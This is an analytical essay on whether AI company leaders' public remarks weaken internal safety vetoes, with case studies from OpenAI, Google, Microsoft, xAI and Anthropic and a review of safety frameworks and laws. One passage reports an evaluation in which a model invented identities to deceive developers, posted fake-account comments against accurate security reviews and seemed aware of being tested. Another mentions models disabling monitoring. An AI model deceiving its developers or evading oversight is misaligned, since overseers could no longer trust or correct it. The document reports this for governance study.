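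Of these cases, this one fits the argument best. A chief executive publicly promised a date, two reviewers objected, and their objection was reportedly no longer in the document when it reached the people who decided. But the second premise predicts that staff who expect to lose will object less, and these reviewers objected a month after Pichai's promise. If his promise weakened anything, it was the resolve of the people above them. Competition also explains the events about as well as the promise does, since ChatGPT's success gave Google a reason to hurry and Pichai a reason to make the promise.

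Gennai's defence relied on calling Bard an experiment. That label took the launch decision away from the reviewers, much as calling the Indian launch a test had made it seem less important than it was. The argument's third premise allows for leaders who override a refusal, replace the person who refuses or rewrite the rule. It is easier for leaders to decide that the rule doesn't cover a particular launch, because they don't have to contradict a reviewer or change the rule for later launches.

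### OpenAI in 2024 and 2026

In October 2023 Altman announced a team to study catastrophic risks. "We aim to set a new high-water mark for quantitative, evidence-based work," he wrote on X. GPT-4o, in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply the team's new testing protocol, but several employees thought the company treated the protocol as an afterthought. The Washington Post reported this in an article carried by the Sun Journal.

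OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, the company invited staff to a party to celebrate the product. One person complained to the Post that the company had planned the party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

An invitation sent to employees generally counts as a public signal here, and a fairly strong one, because finding a serious problem after that would mean cancelling a party for colleagues as well as a launch. But the leaders had already set the date when the invitations went out, so the party is better evidence of their decision than of why the testing was so rushed. Altman's public statements the previous autumn had sent the opposite signal, and they don't seem to have given the testers any extra time.

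A member of the preparedness team gave the Post a more favourable account. He thought a week was enough to finish the tests, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". In April he had agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that the company would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

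Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so leaders had no refusal to override. The compressed timetable would have mattered most if the results had been borderline. A group that doubts a result usually wants another test, which is the hardest thing to ask for when the launch date is fixed and only a few days away. The fallback plan helped somewhat, because a reviewer who finds a problem is in a much better position if the company has already agreed on what it will launch instead. The team's representative still concluded, "Let's not do it again." Jan Leike, who had co-led another of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned within days of the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

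Before OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its leaders had been calling for the industry to pace itself and had paused development of other models over similar concerns, as Jackson pointed out. The exact date of the decision isn't known. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the planned October launch, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

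Waiting hurt OpenAI because its annual developer event was the next day and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also doubted the theory that OpenAI had staged the episode to excite investors, since investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about safety.

Under the same chief executive, OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o in 2024 and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, after he had begun to talk more cautiously. This supports the argument that leaders' public signals affect whether safety staff can block a launch, but the two cases differ. GPT-4o passed its tests, while GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on some of its own. Nobody knows what OpenAI's leaders would have done with a bad result in 2024, though the fallback plan suggests that they would have launched something else. Other events between the two decisions may also explain the change. The Hugging Face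 break-in, two months before the 2026 decision, would be enough to make a chief executive both talk and act more carefully.

Leaders' public statements are less able to explain a contrast within 2026. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, that model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. For instance, it invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. The leaders said the same things publicly about both models, but OpenAI left one on sale and withheld the other, so something else must account for the difference. Two obvious candidates are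 the test scores and the fact that withdrawing a product upsets people who already use it.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies reach such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University was more sceptical, saying that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, "the less change we see". Cancelling a launch is a real change, though perhaps a smaller one than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

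### Murati and the general counsel

Murati gave sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the company's change from a nonprofit to a business. In a recorded deposition, which the court played on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she said no, The Verge reported. Her testimony is the hardest case for an argument about public signals, because Altman made the statement privately and she didn't believe it for long.

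Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. Kwon's version and Altman's were "not the same thing", she said in testimony quoted by Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She then made sure the model went through the board anyway, according to AI Directory. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, which discusses an earlier Wall Street Journal account of the dispute, identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

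Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review, the Piedmont Exedra reported. That assumption contradicts Murati's sworn account, which is the better evidence. Lawyers may base a question on something they only hope to prove, and the judge later reminded the jury that such questions are not evidence.

Altman took the stand six days after the court played the recording. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He conceded that he had occasionally lied and had heard people call him deceptive. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him giving the same general answer to an attack that drew on Murati's testimony. Neither article reports him explaining what he told her about the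 safety board. He may have made an innocent mistake, since a busy executive can easily mistake a lawyer's "probably not" for a ruling. Murati now runs a competing company, so her version calls for some caution too. But she testified that in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), so she doesn't seem to be acting on a grudge.

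If her account is right, Altman's statement would have removed the occasion for refusing by persuading her that no review was due. It didn't lower the chance that a refusal would stand or make refusing riskier for the reviewer. Calling Bard an experiment was the same shortcut, but here somebody checked, and a conversation with the general counsel was enough to stop it.

Altman would not have needed to cite a legal opinion if he could have waived the review himself, so the rule must have carried some weight with both him and Murati. Yet Microsoft ignored the same board in the India test with little consequence. The most likely reason for the difference is that Murati heard about the shortcut while the launch could still be delayed, whereas McCauley heard about the India test afterward.

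A similar check on Altman also succeeded. He told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, found that it had approved only one, according to the Journal account that Mowshowitz summarises. Nobody could have made such a check on ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" because OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the directors, Khaleej Times reported.

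A junior reviewer would find Murati's method harder to copy, because she was chief technology officer and could expect Kwon, the general counsel, to take her call. She also had a factual claim to check, and Kwon could tell her what the legal department had decided. Nobody can look up whether a chief executive who tells a conference "we need to ship faster" would back a refusal to launch. Her testimony therefore does not settle what effect public undercutting has, but it weakens the idea that public words are the main danger. The Deployment Safety Board had trouble over India, the three enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo, and leaders' public remarks play no part in any known account of these cases.

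### Musk and Amodei

Musk has mocked other companies' restrictions on chatbots since before xAI had a chatbot. xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, saying it would answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refused. In early July 2025, Musk told users that Grok had improved significantly. Days later, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler on X, and the company took posts down. Musk launched xAI's next model, Grok 4, the following evening, 9 July. xAI released it without the safety report that most leading labs publish with a new model, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. xAI published a report in August.

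The launches were consistent with what leaders had said beforehand. A later episode suggests how the two might be connected. In January 2026, during an outcry over sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, CNN reported that Musk had told staff at a recent meeting that he was unhappy about restrictions on its image generator. Around the same time, three members of the small safety team announced that they were leaving. CNN didn't establish that they left because of the meeting. If they did, Musk's displeasure led reviewers to leave, which weakens a review more than making them nervous does.

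Musk made his best-known joke on the subject while testifying in the OpenAI case. A lawyer asked whether he knew anything about the company's "safety card", and Musk smiled and replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes the phrase as an informal name for a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. xAI publishes an equivalent called a model card. The joke is weak evidence because Musk could have been showing contempt for the practice or reacting to the lawyer's odd wording, and because he made it in April 2026, long after the launches it might help to explain.

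xAI can't really be compared with itself, because Musk's talk about restrictions has hardly changed. Nor is there any public sign that someone there has the right to refuse a launch. Under a leader who owns the decision and has said for years what he thinks of restrictions, there may be no veto to undercut. The brakes on Grok have come mostly from outside. Harikrishnan (2025), in *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model*, reported that Microsoft gave Grok 4 only a cautious, limited preview on its cloud platform because of safety concerns, although Nadella had moved quickly to add new AI models to the same platform earlier that year. Musk had no authority over that decision, and the company that made it had its own customers to lose.

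Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also matched launches to his public statements, but by slowing them. In September 2026 he published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development. In a second essay, on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers (automated filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm) improved. Some launches had already slipped as a result, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as letting safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

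In the same essay, Amodei postponed the main training of the next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. He wrote that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, including some who had led the effort to make models more capable.

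No reviewer had to refuse anything, because Amodei wanted to wait and had the power to do so. The pause is therefore almost useless as evidence about vetoes, as was OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's reviewers can still learn something about Amodei from the pause, and they have reason to trust it as a signal because it required a sacrifice. A reviewer who was unsure whether a refusal would stand should now be more hopeful. The first real test could come when the classifiers are much better but someone in safety still thinks they aren't good enough.

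The pause also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's written policy. When the company weakened its own commitments earlier that year, it argued against careful developers pausing alone. It then paused alone, at least for a while. Amodei's statements since September were a better guide to what the company would do than the written policy, which suggested it would launch.

### What else could explain the pattern

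The table puts the main cases side by side, with the likeliest alternative cause of both the leader's words and the decision.

| Case | Leader's earlier words | Reviewers' position | Decision, and who made it | What could explain both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows halt, February 2002 | Gates, 15 January 2002: choose security over features | No known dispute | Gates and Windows managers stopped development | The worms of 2001 |
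| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No known public remark; private pressure for speed in October | Joint board had not cleared it; OpenAI advised against it | Microsoft went ahead | The wish to catch Google in search |
| Bard, March 2023 | Pichai, 6 February 2023: public access within weeks | Two reviewers reportedly recommended against it | Senior Google leaders launched it as an experiment | ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Altman, October 2023: rigorous testing | Some staff complained about the one-week tests but expected a pass | OpenAI's leaders kept their date | Words and decision pointed different ways |
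| Recall, June 2024 | Nadella, 3 May 2024: put security first | Not public | Microsoft announced it, then postponed it after outside criticism | The email break-in and pressure from Congress |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Musk, over several years: scorn for restrictions | Not public | Musk launched without a safety report | Musk's own views |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Altman and OpenAI, from August 2026: slow down | Safety staff had concerns | OpenAI withheld it | The Hugging Face break-in |
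| Anthropic's pause, November 2026 | Amodei, September 2026: slow down | No known dispute | Amodei waited | More capable models |

In most of these cases, the launch decision matched what the leader had said. This would happen if leaders' public signals affect whether safety staff can block a launch, but it would also happen if leaders simply say what they intend to do. A leader who has decided to hurry will probably talk about hurrying, and the reviewers may have lost before the speech. A case in which a leader belittled the review when there was little pressure to launch would distinguish the two explanations, but none of these cases fits that description.

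The two exceptions are more informative, and both involve cautious words. Altman's promise of rigour didn't lead to longer testing of GPT-4o, and Nadella's instruction didn't stop Microsoft from announcing Recall. This fits the earlier finding that staff learn very little from praise for safety. So none of the cases shows a leader's careless public remark causing damage that the leader hadn't already decided to cause, which is the evidence the argument most needs.

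These launches are also a skewed sample, because they are the ones people heard about. Journalists found most of them through an angry former employee, a lawsuit or a product that failed in public. Launches where a reviewer quietly got two more weeks of testing, or said nothing, rarely make the news.

The public record of overrides can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company makes 100 launches while its chief executive talks cautiously. Reviewers object to 20 of them, the chief executive overrides 4 of those objections, and journalists find out about 2 of the overrides. Then the chief executive starts to sneer at the review. Over the next 100 launches, reviewers object to only 10, the chief executive overrides 8 of those objections, and journalists find out about 4 of the overrides. The public record correctly shows that overrides have increased, but it doesn't show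 that objections fell by half.

If the sneering frightens reviewers more than that, they might object only twice and be overruled both times. Journalists would then find one scandal, and the company would look twice as safe as it did under the cautious chief executive.

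## Whether written safety commitments hold when leaders contradict them

If a chief executive's speeches leave a reviewer unsure whether a refusal would stand, the reviewer may still be able to cite a written commitment. The protection this gives depends partly on who can change the text. A chief executive can promise in one interview to test every model thoroughly and drop the promise in the next. A company has to follow a procedure to change its safety framework, but the chief executive often controls that procedure. Changing a contract requires the other party's consent, and changing a statute requires a legislature, which companies can lobby but don't control.

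If a written rule reassures staff only when the leader can't set it aside, a leader's contrary statements should weaken public pledges most and statutes least, with frameworks and contracts in between. But this ranking leaves out enforcement. A promise to an outsider helps a reviewer only if the outsider will complain when the company breaks it, and Microsoft faced little consequence when it bypassed the safety board it shared with OpenAI to test GPT-4 in India.

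### Contradicting a rule, changing it and ignoring it

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary OpenAI model, reaches the Critical level, where the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If the chief executive told a journalist that only timid companies halt, that would be undercutting, because the rule would still be in force. Publishing a new framework without the halt would be an open revision. OpenAI could also leave the rule alone, say nothing, and continue training while calling it "evaluation".

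When leaders undercut a written rule, a reviewer can still cite it but has less reason to expect that to work. If the company openly drops the rule, everyone can see the change, and outsiders can ask why. When a company quietly stops applying a rule, the reviewers may be the only people who know, and the chief executive may keep praising it in public.

Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation keeps a rule for show while its staff work differently. The idea comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because governments, customers or professional bodies expect them to, whether or not the rules help anyone do the work. When following a rule would get in the way, the organisation keeps it on paper but lets people carry on as before. It avoids looking closely at what they do, and everyone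 assumes everyone else is acting in good faith.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished between organisations that fail to carry out a policy and those that carry it out faithfully without achieving its purpose. They thought the second problem was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more audits and reports. For example, an AI company could complete every Capabilities Report on time, and an auditor would find nothing missing, even though the company's tests can't detect the danger.

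Decoupling, in which a company keeps a rule for show, is a problem for the argument about public signals. Such a rule is useful to the company only while outsiders believe in it, so its leaders have good reason to praise it. A search for chief executives who belittle their safety rules would miss these companies.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two safety frameworks in force, which allows a fairly direct test of the ranking. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, and the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

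| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | At the Critical level, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security | No instruction to halt; OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with" outside testers if it judges that a launch warrants this and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |
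| Internal use | Covers major AI agents that only staff use, and requires safeguards for Critical models during development | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
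| Who handles changes | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides | The legal department oversees them, a board committee sees major ones, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. This is true of halting, which matters most. The newer framework describes its top level of cyber danger in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, but only the Preparedness Framework requires a halt.

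The criticism is less convincing about outside testing. The older Preparedness Framework uses "will" where the newer framework uses the weaker "may", but OpenAI still decides under the older one whether a launch warrants outside testers. The newer framework also covers a broader range of harms. It counts much smaller disasters as severe and includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI moved the risks of AI persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

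The gap on internal use is harder to judge. A clause about models that get around oversight could well cover the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, but a worried employee can't tell from the phrase "in some cases" which cases are covered.

OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that SB 53 requires, so breaking it exposes the company to penalties. The order to halt, which could cost OpenAI far more than anything else in either document, appears only in the other framework, which OpenAI's leadership can rewrite. This may be cynical, or it may be ordinary legal caution, since companies would probably write down fewer ambitious intentions if all of them became enforceable. Either way, the strongest clause a reviewer can cite is also the least enforceable.

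A company can close the gap between a written rule and its practice by changing the rule, as OpenAI had already done in one respect with its Preparedness Framework. The Decoder noted that the 2025 version came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who then led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". The new version emphasised automated tests that could keep up with more frequent launches, and OpenAI stated in its list of changes that it was giving safety drills a lower priority.

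### The halt clause meets a real model

The halt clause was first seriously tested in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) that the company paused some of the work. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has previously treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. By that standard, the halt clause applied from 7 August.

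OpenAI had no Critical standard to apply. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it hadn't done so. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Two days later it released Astra publicly, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

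Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on the word "specified". The clause doesn't say where OpenAI must specify the safeguards or who must approve them, so the company can reasonably claim that it had specified them by the time it went ahead. Not For Private Gain replies that OpenAI was improvising safeguards as it needed them, when the framework had envisaged standards that already existed. The critics have the stronger argument, because people who write a standard for a model awaiting release know what the model can pass and know that their colleagues want it to pass.

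The halt clause was weak because nobody had specified its most important term while there was still time to do so calmly. No leader needed to belittle the clause for any of this to happen. OpenAI's leaders were talking about slowing down at the time, and they did slow some work.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

There was also a dispute that summer about the people who do the testing. The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made a Preparedness team responsible for evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI (2025) still described the team's work in a February 2025 update on its public pledges. The version of the framework published two months later assigns duties to the advisory group and to leadership but doesn't name the team, so OpenAI could disband the team without violating the framework.

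The Financial Times reported that it did so at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Constantin's account of that report, the company gave responsibility for biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams, apparently without anyone losing a job, and described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture.

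A spokesperson for OpenAI answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. Constantin updated the article and conceded that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

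The two accounts mostly agree about who does what but disagree about whether to call it a team. It would be more useful to know whether anybody below Jain looks at all the risks together. OpenAI warns in its Preparedness Framework that a model good at both hacking and working alone for long periods could disable the monitoring that the company relies on to track every other risk. Specialists working separately could each find their own risk tolerable and miss the combination. Jain may well assess the combined risks herself, and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September suggests that bad news could still reach the company's leaders under the new arrangement.

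Moving the people who assess catastrophic risk could also look like a demotion when it happens shortly after a serious incident, even if the aim was efficiency. The public evidence doesn't show how staff interpreted the move.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy openly. The original 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes its statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment.

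In its place, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. One example is a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a safety reviewer would be under the most pressure to approve a launch.

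Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It wrote that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic also cited slow government action and security requirements that no company could meet alone. It said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

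GovAI reports a further reason: under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A rule with drastic consequences can make people reluctant to look for the facts that would trigger it.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy change closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. GovAI's analysts pointed out that the promise had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version widened it to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They still faulted Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding.

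They ended up more favourable than they began, because they preferred an honest revision to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they noted that it kept its existing safeguards. They also suggested that it could have required board approval for launches above a certain level of capability, while giving up relatively little.

The case for honesty is good, but it is little comfort to staff. Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before it had to keep it, and the requirement for board approval didn't prevent this. A reviewer could reasonably infer that the remaining promises will last as long as the company thinks it can sustain them. By 8 July Anthropic had reached version 3.4, its fourth further revision in less than five months. A rule that may change next month is harder to rely on, even though frequent revision doesn't necessarily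 weaken it.

However, the old policy did change what Anthropic did where the company could act alone and at reasonable expense. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with its own ASL-3 standard. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and promised in version 3.0 to maintain or improve them. But it dropped the part of the policy that might have stopped it from competing.

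### What the law adds

Some written safety commitments have had legal force since January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards before a launch or extensive internal use. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

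SB 53 enforces the safety framework a developer writes for itself rather than setting a standard of safety. A developer can comply by writing a modest framework and following it, or by weakening an ambitious one and publishing its reasons. So the law helps a reviewer when the company ignores its framework, but offers almost no help when the company revises it.

The fine is small, too. If a launch brought in a hypothetical $20 million a day, it would cover the maximum penalty for one violation in 72 minutes. A lawsuit that forced a company to hand over its internal emails might worry executives much more. Not For Private Gain notes that some people have already accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

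SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A chief executive who calls the framework a relic has probably not broken this rule, since that is an opinion and the company may still be complying. The legal risk is much greater for one who praises the framework while staff skip its tests, so California's rule is better suited to catching decoupling than undercutting.

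The European code comes closer to addressing leaders who undercut safety commitments. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, published in 2025, are asked to promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible for serious risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. Its examples include leaders who set the tone by communicating the framework clearly to staff, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, incentives and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. METR (2025) gave risk culture its own heading in a sample framework for companies to adapt.

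A chief executive who publicly mocked the review would be doing roughly the opposite of what the code describes. But the code lists examples of good signs, not separate duties, and a regulator would have trouble penalising a company over one speech. Signing the code is also voluntary, though it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as the company's public summary for the code, allocates responsibility for risk but doesn't describe how the company's leaders will set the tone. The survey may be the most useful item on the list, because a company that ran it every year would have a record of whether staff felt less free to object after a leader's remarks.

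### When leaders are more cautious than the rules

Leaders can also contradict a written rule by asking for more caution than it requires. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He also said that companies shouldn't train models without a strong case that the models will stay under human control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI's rules are looser, since both of its frameworks allow a launch with some risk remaining.

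A reviewer could quote Altman's speech in a meeting, but it gives nobody the right to stop a launch. Staff saw mixed evidence of whether he meant it over the next eight days, as GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed and then news of the three dismissals came out. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework when he spoke, so an easy way for him to show he meant it was to put his standard in the new version.

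Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, describes how Anthropic's leaders also sounded more cautious than its policy. In January, Dario Amodei published a long essay calling AI a "serious civilisational challenge", and in February the company weakened its safety pledge. It then withheld its most powerful model, called for a coordinated industry slowdown, and released the model anyway. Stan treats this as a paradox, but that is only partly fair because a company can want everyone to slow down together without being willing to do it alone.

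Anthropic's policy no longer required the pause that Amodei announced in November, so the pause depended on his judgement and could end if he changed his mind. The worried employees who spoke to Axios that month had heard many cautious speeches, but they had no rule that would still apply if leaders stopped giving them.

### Separating leaders' words from commercial pressure

Commercial pressure is likely to weaken the most burdensome rules, whether or not any leader has mentioned them, whereas a leader who belittles a particular rule is likely to weaken that rule, even if it is easy to follow.

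By this test, the documents point mainly to commercial pressure. Anthropic gave up the promise to pause and moved its most demanding security standards into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept anonymous reporting, the ban on contracts that stop staff from raising safety concerns, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures, all of which cost less than pausing or meeting those standards. OpenAI left the halt out of its legally enforceable framework. In none of these cases is a leader known to have mocked the rule in a speech first. However, lawyers and boards consider changes to written policies over months. A leader's remark is more likely to affect how strictly staff apply a rule day to day, which published documents wouldn't show.

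A count of exceptions would. Suppose a company has an expensive rule that outsiders must test each model for two weeks, and a cheap rule that product teams must file their evidence three days before a review. In one quarter it grants four exceptions to the expensive rule and one to the cheap rule. Then the chief executive jokes on stage about the paperwork. If the next quarter brings five exceptions to the testing rule and seven to the filing rule, the joke is the likelier cause. If it brings ten and one, the company is probably just in a hurry. (All these figures are invented.)

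The timing of speeches can also help. Leaders often talk about speed just after a rival's launch, whereas other people set the dates of court testimony and appearances before legislatures. A researcher could compare the number of exceptions granted in the two weeks after such appearances with the number granted in the two weeks after rivals' launches. The outside reviewers who check Anthropic's compliance with its own procedures could count these exceptions with little extra work, if the company records them.

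## What makes a veto hard to set aside

A company that counts exceptions can find out that a safety rule is weakening, but by then some products have already launched under the weaker rule. In other fields, lawmakers and accident investigators have tried to design gatekeepers who can hold out from the start. Their rules suggest six conditions that make a veto harder for a leader to set aside:

1. The executive who wants the launch can't appoint or remove the person who holds the veto.
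2. Nothing launches without the holder's signature.
3. The holder has their own staff and access to the evidence.
4. A written rule defines what the veto covers.
5. Only a higher body can override a refusal, and it has to record its reasons.
6. The holder is safe from punishment for refusing, or risks punishment for wrongly approving.

### What the conditions do to the reviewer's expectations

In the earlier calculation, the reviewer refused only if q, the chance that a refusal would stand, was above K/(V + K), which was one third. The chief executive's "ship it" remark lowered q from 0.6 to 0.27.

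Giving the override to a higher body makes q less sensitive to such remarks, because they are much weaker evidence of what the board wants than of what the chief executive wants. Suppose the chief executive has to ask the board for an override, and the board agrees half the time. After the remark, the reviewer thinks there is a 73% chance that the chief executive will ask. The chance of an override is then about 36%, so q is 0.64 and the reviewer refuses. If the board agrees nine times in ten, q is about 0.35, which is only just high enough for the reviewer to refuse. Having to record their reasons should make directors a little more reluctant to agree, since the record could come out in court if the product hurts someone.

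An executive who can replace the reviewer has little need to override a veto. Control over the reviewer's job also affects V, the value of winning to the reviewer, because V is lower when the opponent can retaliate, as Thiokol's customer could.

A veto is harder to set aside when a launch requires the reviewer's signature. The product team then has to convince the reviewer to approve the launch, whereas otherwise the reviewer would have to convince someone to stop it. An executive who wants to avoid the reviewer also has to break a rule openly, which is harder than ignoring an email from the reviewer.

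Staff and access to evidence determine whether the reviewer finds a problem in time to refuse. They probably raise q too, because a refusal backed by test results is harder to overrule than one based on a bad feeling. The written scope determines whether the reviewer gets to decide at all. A rule covering anything the public could use would have applied to Google's Bard, despite the argument that it was only an experiment.

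Protection from punishment lowers K, the cost of refusing and losing. Liability instead makes it costly to sign. If signing carries an expected penalty of L, refusing is the better choice when

q > (K − L)/(V + K)

With V at 10, K at 5 and L at 3, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.13, so a reviewer who sees a 0.27 chance of prevailing refuses despite expecting to lose. If L is above 5, the reviewer refuses no matter how small that chance is, which may also lead them to block products that should launch.

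### A signature on every batch of medicine

Among existing gatekeepers, the Qualified Person (QP) in European drug manufacturing comes closest to holding a real veto. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every manufacturer of medicines to have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. A company can't get a manufacturing authorisation without one. Before a batch goes on sale, the QP must certify in a register that the batch meets the legal requirements, and the register must stay open to inspectors for at least five years.

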